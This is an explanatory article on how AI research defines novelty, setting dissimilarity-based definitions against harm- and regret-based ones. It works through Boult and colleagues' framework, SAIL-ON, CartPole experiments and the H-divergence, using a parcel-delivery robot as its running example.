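# Defining novelty by its effect on performance: task-relevant change, harmless change and regret

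## What do novelty, dissimilarity and regret mean here?

In artificial intelligence research, novelty roughly means a change in an agent's surroundings that neither its training nor its designers prepared it for. A system that performed well in the laboratory may fail without warning after such a change, so researchers want agents that can detect novelty and cope with it. But surroundings always change a little, and researchers have not agreed on which changes count as novelty. Some include any sufficiently large departure from past experience, while others include only changes that make the agent perform worse.

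Suppose a robot carries parcels between the offices of one building. It navigates with a laser scanner, reads door numbers with a camera, and has spent some months learning the floor plan. One week the management repaints the white walls green. Then a stack of crates blocks the robot's usual corridor, builders cut a new door that opens a shorter way to the post room, and the cleaners switch to a polish that leaves the floor slippery. Someone walking through the building might well call all four changes novel. The robot's owner, who has to send an engineer to look into every alarm, may care only about the crates and the polish.

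### The terms

The robot's *task* is to deliver parcels quickly. The *world state* describes everything in the building that could affect that task, including the positions and colours of the walls and doors and the grip of the floor. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021). In that framework, the agent never has direct access to the world state, only to an *observation*, which is what its sensors produce from that state. For example, the camera image shows green paint, but neither the image nor the laser scan shows the floor's grip.

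A *policy* is the rule that turns the robot's observations so far into its next action. *Loss* measures how badly the robot does on its task, such as the minutes a delivery takes, so lower is better. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses the same set-up, with a loss, which it calls a cost, for running a given policy in a given environment over a fixed period. For a robot arm, the loss could be 0 if the arm lifts the object and 1 if it does not.

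*Regret* is the agent's loss minus the loss of the best available action or policy in the same situation. If the crates have made every route slow and the robot takes the best one left, its delivery is slow but its regret is zero. Its regret is positive if it delivers in the usual time when the new door offers a quicker route.

*Dissimilarity* is a non-negative score of how different two states are. It need not behave like a physical distance. The score from one state to another may differ from the score in the opposite direction, and two physically distinct states may score zero if they are identical for the purposes of the task. A *threshold* determines which scores count as novel. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the framework, describes it as the most dissimilarity allowed between items that the task treats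 as the same. A moved chair counts as novel if the threshold is low, but if it is high enough, even the crates do not.

The remaining terms concern populations of situations. A *distribution* describes how often each kind of morning in the building occurs. Statistical learning theory assumes that a single distribution generates both the training data and the data the system meets later. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes the usual alternative, in which the learner observes one distribution in training and another, novel one appears only at test time, with some frequency. Data from the novel distribution are *out of distribution*. A novel distribution does not require a new object. If crates blocked the corridor one day in fifty during training and now block it every other day, the distribution has shifted even though each morning looks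 familiar.

### Why someone has to choose which differences count

Boult and Scheirer (2024) write in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the book that grew out of the framework, that an environment can be configured in a "practically infinite number of ways". For the robot, Tuesday differs from Monday in the light, the dust, the date and the position of every chair. One might try to define novelty by listing the properties of each situation and calling a situation novel if it shares few of them with any past situation.

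The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that counting shared properties alone cannot measure similarity. Suppose we describe the building by whether its walls are white, its corridor is clear and its floor has grip. That gives eight possible situations. If a "property" is any way of sorting those eight into yes and no, including "white or slippery but not both", there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. For any two different situations, a quarter of the properties hold of both and a quarter hold of neither, so the two always agree on exactly 128. By this count, a building with green walls is no closer to the original than one with green walls, crates and a slippery floor. To rank one as closer, someone has to give some properties more weight than others.

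Psychologists studying human judgement made a similar point. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin observed in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers have endlessly many things in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) recalls Murphy and Medin's conclusion that how much a feature counts depends on the context and the task, so there is no single answer to how similar two objects are.

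The task seems a natural basis for the weights, and Boult and colleagues make their dissimilarity scores depend on it. But they caution against deciding in advance what matters to the task, because a novel state may affect it in ways nobody predicted. For example, a designer might ignore wall colour for a robot that steers by laser, but new paint could absorb the laser's light and disrupt its steering.

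### Two candidate answers

Under a *dissimilarity-based definition*, a state is novel if its dissimilarity to everything experienced so far, measured by a chosen score, exceeds a chosen threshold. Under a *harm-based definition*, a change is novel, or out of distribution, only if it lowers a specified agent's performance or raises its regret. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts* takes the harm-based approach, with a detector meant to be insensitive to changes in the environment that do not hurt the robot's performance.

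Here is how the four changes come out, assuming that the robot keeps to its learned route wherever it can.

| Change | Effect on delivery time | Dissimilarity-based definition | Harm-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | None | Novel, if colour has weight in the score | Not novel |
| Blocked corridor | Longer | Novel | Novel if harm means worse performance; if it means regret, only when the robot misses the best detour |
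| New door | None | Novel | Novel only if harm means regret |
| Slippery floor | Longer, because the robot skids | Novel if the score compares world states; possibly not if it compares observations | Novel |

Each column has a conditional answer. Under the dissimilarity-based definition, the answer depends on what the score compares and how it weighs the parts. The harm-based answer depends on what counts as harm, which is hard to decide for the new door because the robot performs exactly as it did before but is now wasting time.

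The same split appears in how robotics researchers use "out of distribution". Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, found no generally agreed definition of the term and distinguished two ideas behind it. One is distributional shift, meaning that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, regardless of the model used. The other is a model's *domain of competence*, the range of inputs on which its predictions can be trusted. Judging competence requires a measure of performance, which in their example of a delivery drone could be how well it lands.

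The two ideas overlap but are not the same. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may predict badly on a rare input even when the distribution has not changed, because the training set contained too few examples like it. In the building, that would be a corner the robot seldom visits and has always handled badly. Poor performance there does not indicate that anything has changed, which is one reason to be careful about inferring novelty from failure.

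### Where the question came from

Much of this discussion began in image recognition. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues objected that almost all tests of recognition software were "closed set", meaning that every class of object in the test had also appeared in training. This is rarely true outside the laboratory. A biologist may want software to pick out one species of fish, but the camera will also record everything else in the water. An *open-set* classifier must therefore be able to assign an input to a known class or reject it as unknown.

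Scheirer and colleagues explain geometrically why ordinary classifiers fail at this. A support vector machine, a standard method at the time, separates dogs from other known classes with a plane. It labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon may well land on that side if the machine has seen no examples of raccoons. Scheirer and colleagues added a second plane to close off the "dog" region. They placed the two planes by balancing errors on the training data against what they called open space risk, the share of the "dog" region that lies far from known examples. This approach is based on dissimilarity, because the classifier should stop assigning labels beyond a certain distance from known examples.

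They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

With ten classes in training, the same ten as targets, and thirty in the test, openness is 1 − √(20 ÷ 40), or about 29 per cent. If the test contains only the ten known classes, openness is zero. The formula counts classes and has no term for how serious a mistake is. This omission matters little here, because a classifier that cannot reject an image gets every image from an unknown class wrong, so the two candidate definitions seldom give different results.

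They begin to differ once the system acts in a world, as the delivery robot does. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up that wider problem in February 2019 with a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator asked what a chess program would do if the rules changed mid-game, so that the board grew or rooks moved like bishops. Work began that November, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and the programme finished in 2023.

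Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how the programme ran. Ten teams built agents and six teams built tests, with a firewall between them so that the agents' designers would not know the novelties in advance. The programme sorted novelties into eight types according to what changes: objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, the environment, goals or events. Its chess examples include a board with extra columns, which would make most chess programs fail, and an opponent who takes more time over each move, which need not affect a program's performance at all.

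The 2021 framework, which came out of SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group, opens with the question from the slow-opponent example. Boult and colleagues ask whether a "noticeable change in the world that does not impact an agent's task performance" counts as a novelty, as in the green-walls example. They also ask about a change that affects performance but that the agent cannot directly perceive, such as the slippery floor, and about a random sensor error in an unchanged world.

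### Defining by harm and sorting by harm

The claim that *only harmful change is novel* is easily confused with the claim that *novelties can be sorted by harm*. Under the first claim, the green walls were never a novelty, and a robot that reports them has raised a false alarm. Under the second claim, the walls can be a novelty and the report correct, even though the novelty is classed as harmless. The claims also differ if the owner buys a new robot that, unlike the old one, steers by the colour of the walls. Under the first claim, the repainting is novel for the new robot but not for the old one. Under the second claim, it is novel for both, but harmless for the old robot and harmful for the new one.

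The framework makes only the second claim. Boult and colleagues define novelty by dissimilarity. They note that some novel states are neither of interest nor a risk, and they use regret to distinguish these from the rest. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework to software that transcribes handwriting. New characters, new writers and new page backgrounds all count as novelties, even if they don't make the transcription worse.

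*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also sorts novelties by their effect, including changes that help. It defines novelty as a sudden change in the mechanics or properties of the environment, and studies it in a grid world where an agent fetches keys and opens doors to reach a goal. A *barrier* novelty makes the best solutions longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A *shortcut* novelty makes them shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key. A *delta* novelty leaves their length unchanged, as when a different key now opens the door. The robot's crates are a barrier and its new door is a shortcut. But these categories are based on the best solution, and the effect on the agent may be different. An agent that has learned to fetch the yellow key may fail outright when only the blue one works, even though the best solution is the same length as before.

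The wording of the first claim does appear in work by the same circle of researchers. In their introduction to the field, Holder and colleagues characterise open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes that "degrade an agent's performance". This phrase describes a field of research rather than defining "novelty", but it includes harm as a condition. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues give what they call the SAIL-ON definition, which describes novelty as a sudden, unannounced and persistent change in the entities of an environment or their behaviour. This definition does not require harm. Their first example is a house in which extra sensors come on. Software that infers what the inhabitant is doing can detect the change from the data, and if it keeps using its old model it performs exactly as well as before.

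## What part does regret play in the 2021 framework?

Boult and colleagues would count the extra sensors in the smart home as a novelty without first checking whether the software still performs well. They use regret later, to separate novelties that harm an agent's performance from those that do not, because their definitions start with the world and end with the agent.

### From the world state to the agent's action

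Boult and colleagues write the world state *w* as a list of numbers. The list can be limited to the region the agent samples while it works, or to whatever is relevant to the task.

A *perceptual operator* P turns the world state into an observation, x = P(w), which contains no more numbers than the world state. The robot's operator consists of the camera, the laser scanner and any processing before the signal reaches the control program. Boult and colleagues treat all of this as external to the agent. The agent cannot distinguish world states that differ only in parts the operator does not sense, so a robot on the second floor cannot tell whether someone has moved the furniture on the fourth.

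The agent has an internal state, such as the robot's estimate of where it is and which corridors are clear. Its *state recognition function* f takes the latest observation and the internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. The action changes the world, which produces the next observation. An image classifier fits this scheme if its "action" is the label it gives to a picture.

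The *experience tensor* E is an array that records every world state the agent has been through. It is separate from the agent's memory, so if the owner wipes the robot's memory overnight, yesterday's corridor is still in E and is not novel this morning. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework to software that names what people are doing in videos. It relaxes this rule for real equipment by allowing the record of observations to have a limited capacity, so a scene that has dropped out of the record counts as novel when it returns.

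Two *dissimilarity functions* compare a new state with past experience. D_w compares world states, and D_o compares the observations they produce. Both functions depend on the task, and each has its own threshold, δ_w for D_w and δ_o for D_o.

Boult and colleagues speak of "theories" of novelty in the plural because each choice of spaces, functions and thresholds gives a different theory, even for a single task. In Boult and Scheirer's 2024 book, each chapter on a particular domain, from pole-balancing to Monopoly, defines its own dissimilarity and regret. A theory provides a test for whether a given state is novel and does not need a recipe for producing novelties, just as an equation can define a shape without giving a way to draw it. Boult and colleagues argue that a theory built on such a recipe must be incomplete, because the changes it can generate form a closed world.

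### Three tests for novelty

A new world state is a *world novelty* if even its closest match in the agent's experience is too dissimilar:

min D_w(w, w_new) > δ_w, over all past world states w in E

Suppose the threshold is 5. If this morning's building scores 40 against most past mornings but 3 against one morning last spring, it is not novel. Only an *oracle*, someone with access to both E and D_w, can apply this test. The world state can include frequencies, so a familiar object that turns up more often than before can be a world novelty.

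*Observation novelty* has the same form but uses the other function:

min D_o(w, w_new) > δ_o, over all past world states w in E

By this test, a robot can observe something new in a familiar building. For example, a transmission fault may garble its image of a corridor it has passed many times. The test can also apply to sequences of observations. A polished floor may look the same as before, but if the walls keep moving past after the robot brakes, the sequence shows a change in how things move. An agent can rarely apply this test exactly, because it would need to know D_o and to have stored every input.

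*Agent novelty* depends on the agent's own response. A designer may reserve a set of internal states, N, to mean that something is new. An observation is an agent novelty if f maps it to a state in N or cannot match it to any state. A wrong match does not count, so if the robot mistakes the stack of crates for a closed door, it has not registered a novelty.

### When the tests disagree

Boult and colleagues name the main combinations of test results. A novelty is *unanimous* if it passes all three tests, as when the crates are there, the camera shows them, and the robot registers something new. It is *imperceptible* if the world is novel but the observation is not. Prijatelj and colleagues give the example of a team match in which something happens off camera and all the players stop and stare, so the camera records the staring but not its cause. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* mentions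 the microscopic composition of a document's paper, which a human examiner could discover but a camera cannot.

A *faux* novelty is an observation novelty or an agent novelty without a world novelty. It may start in the sensors, as with the garbled picture, or in the agent. For example, activity-recognition software that can recognize "walking the dog" might report a new activity when shown three dogs on a leash.

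A novelty is *ignored* if the world or the observation is novel but the agent does not register it. An agent may ignore every novelty and still perform well. The types also overlap. For example, if the robot does not register the garbled picture, the novelty is both faux and ignored.

In one combination, the agent registers a world novelty that the sensors miss. Boult and colleagues class this case as imperceptible. Prijatelj and colleagues call it *unverifiable*, and explain that the agent may have made a lucky guess or relied on knowledge that its designers built in.

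### Three kinds of regret

None of this depends on how well the agent does its task. To bring performance in, Boult and colleagues define the regret of an action *a*, taken on an observation *x*, as

R_o(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*)

where ℓ is the loss and a* is the best action given the same observation. This is *observation regret*. *World regret*, R_w, judges the action against the full world state instead. *Agent regret* belongs to the particular agent, which may be a poor one. It can then be higher than observation regret, which Boult and colleagues say should refer to an oracle or to the best agent working from the observed data.

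The polished floor shows how world regret and observation regret can differ. Suppose the usual corridor normally takes five minutes and a carpeted route takes seven. After the polishing, the corridor takes ten minutes because the robot skids. The robot detects nothing unusual and takes the corridor. Its world regret is three minutes, because someone who knew about the polish would have chosen the carpeted route. Its observation regret is zero, because the corridor was the best choice given what its sensors had detected.

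Only an oracle can compute world regret, because the calculation requires the true state of the world. Prijatelj and colleagues add that even experimenters never truly know that state and approximate it with labelled examples. An agent can approximate observation regret, especially if someone later supplies the right answers. But the best decision on limited information can still turn out badly, so a robot that judged itself by the ten-minute delivery might record regret where there should be none.

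The formula for regret requires an action and its cost, so regret can't be calculated before the robot drives onto the polished floor. Boult and colleagues also give the more basic reason that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known. The general definition of dissimilarity requires only the new state and the past ones, so an oracle could in principle call the floor novel before the robot moves.

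### Managed and nuisance novelty

A *managed novelty* is a world novelty for which agent regret, written R_f, stays below a small number:

R_f(w) < ε

Boult and colleagues speak of a *nuisance novelty* when its world regret and its observation regret "significantly disagree".

Managed novelty differs slightly from harmless novelty. The crates are a managed novelty if the robot takes the best detour, even if the delivery is very late. The new door is not managed if the robot keeps to its old route. In other cases, a novelty is both managed and harmless. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* gives the example of a document in a new language that uses familiar characters, which the software can transcribe about as well as before.

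The polished floor is a nuisance novelty, with a world regret of three minutes and an observation regret of zero. The two regrets can also differ because of what a tester requires. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The program receives only numbers such as positions and speeds, so it cannot detect a change in the cart's colour. If world regret includes a penalty for failing to detect that change, the two regrets will differ.

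The 2021 paper has a similar case, in which a second cart and pole are out of sight and never affect the first. A change to the hidden pole is managed if the task is only to balance the visible one. The same change is a nuisance if world regret also depends on detecting it, even though the agent may behave identically in both cases.

### The table of subtypes

Boult and colleagues combine the three tests with world regret and observation regret, each either above or below a threshold, which gives 32 cells. When only one of the regrets is high, they use the same name whichever one it is, so three columns are enough.

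| World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Both regrets high | Regrets disagree | Both regrets low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous with regret | Unanimous nuisance | Unanimous managed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | Ignored nuisance | Ignored managed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | Imperceptible nuisance | Managed imperceptible |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible ignored | Imperceptible ignored nuisance | Managed imperceptible |
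| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | Faux nuisance | Managed faux |
| No | Yes | No | Faux ignored | Faux ignored nuisance | Managed faux |
| No | No | Yes | Faux | Faux nuisance | Managed faux |
| No | No | No | No novelty | No-novelty nuisance | No novelty |

In the robot's building, the more important cells might look like this:

| Cell | Example |
|---|---|
| Unanimous with regret | The robot registers the crates and waits for someone to clear them, although it can see an open detour. |
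| Unanimous managed | The robot registers the crates and takes the best detour. |
| Ignored | The camera shows the post room through the new door, but the robot treats the door as wall and goes the long way round. |
| Ignored managed | The robot does not register the green paint and delivers as before. |
| Ignored nuisance | A new mirror puts phantom obstacles into the laser scan. The robot drives straight at them and arrives on time. |
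| Imperceptible ignored nuisance | The robot turns onto the polished floor, which looks as it always did, and skids. |
| Managed imperceptible | Electricians lay a cable above the ceiling, where the sensors do not reach and the task is unaffected. |
| Faux | A garbled picture makes the robot stop and call for help, although its laser scan shows a clear corridor. |
| Managed faux | The robot registers the garbled picture, checks the laser scan and drives on. |
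| No novelty, with both regrets high | Nothing has changed, and the robot handles a seldom-visited corner as badly as ever. |

In the mirror example, only observation regret is high. Driving at an obstacle was a bad decision judged by the scan, even though it was the right decision in the actual corridor.

### Dissimilarity decides, and regret sorts

High regret is neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty. In the bottom row of the first table, one cell is for an agent that does badly by both measures when nothing is novel. The cell beside it covers ordinary bad luck, as when the robot chooses the lift that is usually quicker and finds it full. The right-hand column contains novelties for which both regrets are low.

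The formulas for world novelty and observation novelty use dissimilarity, experience and a threshold, while the formula for agent novelty uses only the agent's response. None of them includes regret. A change must qualify as a world novelty before regret is used to decide whether it is managed. So a harmless change that exceeds the threshold is a novelty, and it is a managed novelty if it leaves the agent with almost no regret.

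The definitions of managed and nuisance novelty depend on regret, but those of the three basic types don't. One sentence in the 2021 paper might suggest otherwise, since it describes both dissimilarity and regret operators as "critical to our definitions".

Later work by members of the same group supports this reading. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* lists a regret measure among the components of a "novelty space", but identifies a state as novel by its dissimilarity to earlier states. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, drop regret from the components. They replace the separate spaces for world, observation and agent with one general space, and decide whether a state in it is novel using only the set of possible states, a dissimilarity measure and the observations so far.

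Harm can still enter the decision through the choice of dissimilarity function. Dissimilarity depends on the task, and Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer explicitly allow a measure that ignores task-irrelevant changes. A designer could choose a function that returns zero whenever the agent's loss stays the same. The green walls would then not be novel, and the framework would classify changes the same way as a harm-based definition, with any circularity that involves. The definitions allow this, but Boult and colleagues do not use them this way. In their CartPole example, they count a change in the strength of the push as a managed novelty even though the old controller balances the pole as well as before.

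### Gaps in the definitions

In their 2022 paper, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues called the 2021 paper "a nice start" but said that its model was neither operational nor precise, and that it ignored uncertainty. Some of the gaps are small, such as the notation for agent regret, which is R_a in the caption of the paper's main diagram but R_f in the text. The two presumably mean the same thing, but neither has a formula. The symbol a* also has two meanings. In the definition of regret, it is the best action in the present situation, so its regret is always zero. In the CartPole experiment, it is the action that would have been best before the change, and its regret can be positive afterwards.

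A more serious problem is that the definition of managed novelty uses agent regret, while the table uses world regret and observation regret. Suppose the best possible agent with the robot's sensors would cope easily with green walls, but the actual robot steers by colour and gets lost. If observation regret refers to that best agent, as the text recommends, and world regret is also judged by the best agent's actions, the table classes the repainting as "managed" but the written definition does not. The "managed faux" cells also contradict the definition, because it requires a world novelty.

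The paper does not say how large a gap between the regrets counts as significant. The table suggests that two regrets disagree when one is above its threshold and the other is not. But if both thresholds are one minute, regrets of 1.1 and 0.9 minutes disagree, while regrets of 2 and 60 minutes agree. The 2022 paper replaces this with a statistical test for one kind of nuisance novelty.

Boult and colleagues also leave the dissimilarity thresholds to the task and the user's requirements, and give no procedure for setting them. This matters more than the vagueness about regret, because the thresholds determine what is novel. The 2022 paper partly addresses this by adding a dissimilarity measure for the agent, with a threshold estimated from the extreme values in training.

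The papers that apply the framework do not use its terms consistently either. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* uses "observation regret" for whatever the agent treats as important, such as the loss function of a neural network. Its example of a nuisance novelty is a stain that the software keeps mistaking for a character. The stain raises the error rate but supposedly matters little in the world. But the paper also measures world regret by the error rate, so it is hard to see how world regret could be low.

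*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* uses "nuisance novelty" for any novelty irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of someone's new clothes. It also cites the 2021 definition, under which a dancer's new shirt is a managed novelty if the software still recognises dancing and both regrets stay low. The shirt becomes a nuisance only if it makes the two regrets diverge. The experiments do not calculate observation regret, which would have required more information about how the cameras captured each video. Instead, Prijatelj and colleagues altered videos in six ways that were not used in training two recognition models. Both models performed worse on the altered videos, especially when the colours were inverted or the picture was rotated.

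## What does regret add to a measure of difference?

Boult and colleagues tried out their definitions on the standard two-dimensional version of CartPole, a pole-balancing task. It runs in a simulator, so an experimenter can change one property of the world and leave the rest alone. The experimenter can then measure how different the new world is and how well the program does in it, and check whether the two are correlated.

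### Problems with plain distance

A short list of numbers defines a CartPole world. Some are fixed properties, such as gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the length of the pole (1.0), the force of each push (10) and any other horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). Others change from moment to moment, such as the angle of the pole. The simplest way to compare two worlds is by the Euclidean distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

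Boult and colleagues object that this distance depends on the choice of units. Suppose the lists give mass in kilograms and length in metres. Doubling the cart's mass then scores 1 and lengthening the pole by half scores 0.5, so the heavier cart looks like the bigger change. If the lists give length in centimetres instead, the longer pole scores 50 and looks like the bigger change.

They also object that Euclidean distance doesn't account for how much each variable affects what happens next or how the task turns out. Raising the push force from 10 to 11 and adding a steady sideways force of 1 both score 1, although only the sideways force makes much difference to which way to push the cart. Two runs in the same world also score above zero if the pole starts at slightly different angles, which nobody would call a novelty.

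Statisticians often make variables with different units comparable by dividing each one by its usual spread. That doesn't help much here, because gravity and the sideways force never vary before the change, so their spread is zero.

### Comparing what happens next

Boult and colleagues instead compare what two worlds do from the same starting point. They take a program that acts optimally in the first world, *w*, and run it in the second, *w′*. At each step they note the observation x, which consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. They set both worlds to that observation, while each keeps its own gravity, push force and so on. Then they apply the same push, a*, in both worlds and compare the next observations:

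D_o(w, w′) = average of (next observation in w − next observation in w′)²

The average covers all the observations the program receives in the second world, from different random starts. World dissimilarity has the same form but compares full world states.

The result is roughly the average error a program makes if it learned to predict one world and is then run in another. If the program predicts that the delivery robot will stop 10 centimetres after braking and the robot slides for 40, the error is 30 centimetres, whether or not the parcel arrives late.

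Any two states of the same world now score zero, wherever the pole starts. Gravity counts only through its effect on the motion, so its units no longer matter. The units of the observations still matter, because the last step adds squared differences in position, speed and angle. Recording the angle in degrees instead of radians would multiply its contribution to the total by more than 3,000. Boult and colleagues claim only that this kind of comparison would "reduce dependency on units".

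The score also depends on which agent's pushes the calculation uses. When nobody can find an optimal program for a task, Boult and colleagues allow any reference agent, but they warn that a different one may give a different score. Even with optimal programs, the score from *w* to *w′* can differ from the score from *w′* to *w*, because reversing the direction changes both the program and the states it visits.

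*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) takes a similar approach with agents that learn a model of how the world behaves. A large gap between the state the model predicted and the state that followed is a sign of novelty.

### The CartPole experiment

Every 0.02 seconds, the program in the experiment simulates one step ahead for a push to the left and a push to the right, and chooses the one that should leave the pole closer to upright and still. It gives the pole's angle a weight of 1 and its angular speed a weight of 0.005, and ignores the cart's position and speed. Boult and colleagues call the program near-optimal. It is also *non-adaptive*, meaning its simulations keep using the original gravity, pole length and forces even after the real ones have changed.

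The loss at each step is 1 if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 minus the average loss. Boult and colleagues tested programs in worlds where a property had a different value from the one the program assumed, and averaged the dissimilarity over 20 random starts.

Boult and colleagues plotted dissimilarity for the push force and for the sideways force, and in both cases it grew with the gap between the program's assumed value and the real one. To their surprise, the reward stayed flat over a wide range of push forces. It fell only near the extremes, where no choice of pushes could keep the pole up. Reasonable changes to gravity and pole length did not affect it either. But an unmodelled sideways force lowered the reward, and a larger one lowered it more.

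The likely reason is that the program chooses only the direction of a push. Suppose that without a push the pole would end the step 3 units to the right of upright, and that the program predicts a push will move it by 1 unit. Pushing right swings the pole left, so the program predicts 2 units for a push to the right and 4 for a push to the left, and it pushes right. If pushes are actually twice as strong, the results are 1 and 5. Both predictions are wrong, but pushing right is still the better choice.

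A sideways force moves both results in the same direction. If it moves them 4 units to the left, a push to the right leaves the pole at −2 and a push to the left leaves it exactly upright. The program still pushes right, which is now a mistake. Boult and colleagues likewise explain, in general terms, that a horizontal force directly affects which action the program should choose. A wrong value for gravity also moves both results the same way, but only further towards the side where the pole already leans, so the better push usually stays the same.

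The program with the wrong push force mispredicts every step and still balances the pole, which makes it a clear case of difference without harm. Boult and colleagues use regret to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If the regret of the non-adaptive program is zero, a near-optimal agent can ignore the novelty, but if it is positive, the agent can do better by updating its world model.

The physics of the cart suggests that no threshold on dissimilarity could separate the harmful change from the harmless one, as regret does. The improved measure takes account of how each variable affects the motion, but not of how it affects the task. The push and the sideways force add together, so an error of 2 in the program's value for either one makes its prediction of the next state wrong by about the same amount. The two changes therefore get almost the same score, and a threshold high enough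 to exclude the harmless one would exclude the harmful one too.

The finding that a wrong push force does no harm also depends on the loss function. A program that lets the pole swing to 11 degrees gets the same reward as one that holds it almost still. If the loss also penalised swinging, the change in push force might well be harmful.

Boult and colleagues counted the changes in this experiment as novelties because their dissimilarity was above zero, so the threshold was effectively zero. By that standard, a push of 10.001 instead of 10 is a novelty. That threshold works in a deterministic simulator, where an unchanged world scores exactly zero, but a real robot's predictions are always slightly wrong, so even an unchanged world would score above zero.

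### A divergence based on decisions

In the CartPole example, dissimilarity and regret are separate numbers. *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) combines them in a single measure, the *H-divergence*. It compares two distributions by how much the loss increases when one decision is made for both instead of a separate one for each.

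They start from a quantity that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1962. The *H-entropy* of a distribution p is the lowest average loss that someone can achieve by choosing a single action before knowing which situation will come up:

H(p) = min over actions a of the average loss ℓ(x, a), with x drawn from p

In the simplest version of the divergence, we mix the two distributions half and half, find the H-entropy of the mixture, and subtract the average of the two separate H-entropies:

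D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½(H(p) + H(q))

D can't be negative, because choosing the best action for each distribution separately is always at least as good as choosing one action for both.

Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1, whatever the weather, and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 3. If the chance of rain is r, the average loss from going without is 3r, so carrying the umbrella is better when r is above one third.

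Two towns have rain chances of 0.1 and 0.2. Going without is best in both, at an average cost of 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second. In the mixture, the chance of rain is 0.15 and going without costs 0.45 on average. The divergence is 0.45 − ½(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.

If the chances of rain are instead 0.1 and 0.6, going without the umbrella is still best in the first town, with an expected loss of 0.3, but carrying it is best in the second, with a loss of 1. In the mixture the chance of rain is 0.35, so the expected loss is 1.05 without the umbrella and 1 with it. The divergence is 1 − ½(0.3 + 1) = 0.35. This is the average regret of someone who follows the best single rule for both towns, which is to carry the umbrella. Their regret is 0.7 in the first town and zero in the second.

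| Rain chances | Difference | Best action in each town | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | Go without; go without | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.5 | Go without; carry | 0.35 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 | Go without; carry | 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.5 | Carry; carry | 0 |

For a yes-or-no event like rain, the second column is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The last pair is five times as far apart as the third by this measure, but only the third pair requires different decisions. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, the divergence is above zero if and only if no action is optimal for both distributions.

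The paper applies the measure to climate change, comparing the weather of 1981–1999 with that of 2000–2019 at stations around the world. For farming, the action is the choice of one crop for a whole period, and the losses come from a model trained on national crop yields. For energy, the action is the choice of a mix of solar, wind and traditional generation. The resulting maps for farming and energy differ because a region's weather can change in a way that affects its power supply more than its crops. The German institute appliedAI reproduces the maps in its review of the paper and explains in a caption that the large changes at high latitudes matter less to agriculture because few people farm there.

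The user can choose any loss for an H-divergence, so it measures harm only if the chosen loss does. For example, the "action" could be choosing a statistical model of the data, and the loss could be how badly the model fits. Two distributions then differ if different models fit them best. Zhao and colleagues show that some choices of loss reproduce well-known measures of plain difference, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With a loss suited to the data, an H-divergence can also detect plain differences better than other methods. In a test with 200 samples from a set of handwritten digits, it detected the difference between two distributions every time, while the best of six rival methods did so about 56 per cent of the time.

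### The cost of keeping an old decision

H-divergence measures the extra loss from a compromise between two distributions. An agent already at work usually has a different problem, because it chose its action for the old distribution and is still using it in the new one. Someone who never carries an umbrella in the dry town, and still doesn't after moving to the wet one, has a loss of 1.8 a day instead of 1, a regret of 0.8. Someone who moves the other way and goes on carrying an umbrella has a regret of 0.7. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that decision theorists have long known that every loss function gives rise to a divergence of this kind.

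Liu and Liu extend it to populations in which each person gets their own decision. Suppose half of a clinic's patients do best on drug A and half on drug B, and the clinic prescribes each patient the right one. A patient on the wrong drug has a regret of 10. A year later 70 per cent need A and 30 per cent need B, but the clinic hasn't changed any prescriptions. At least 20 per cent of the patients are now on the wrong drug, so the average regret is at least 2. It is higher if some patients have gone from needing A to needing B.

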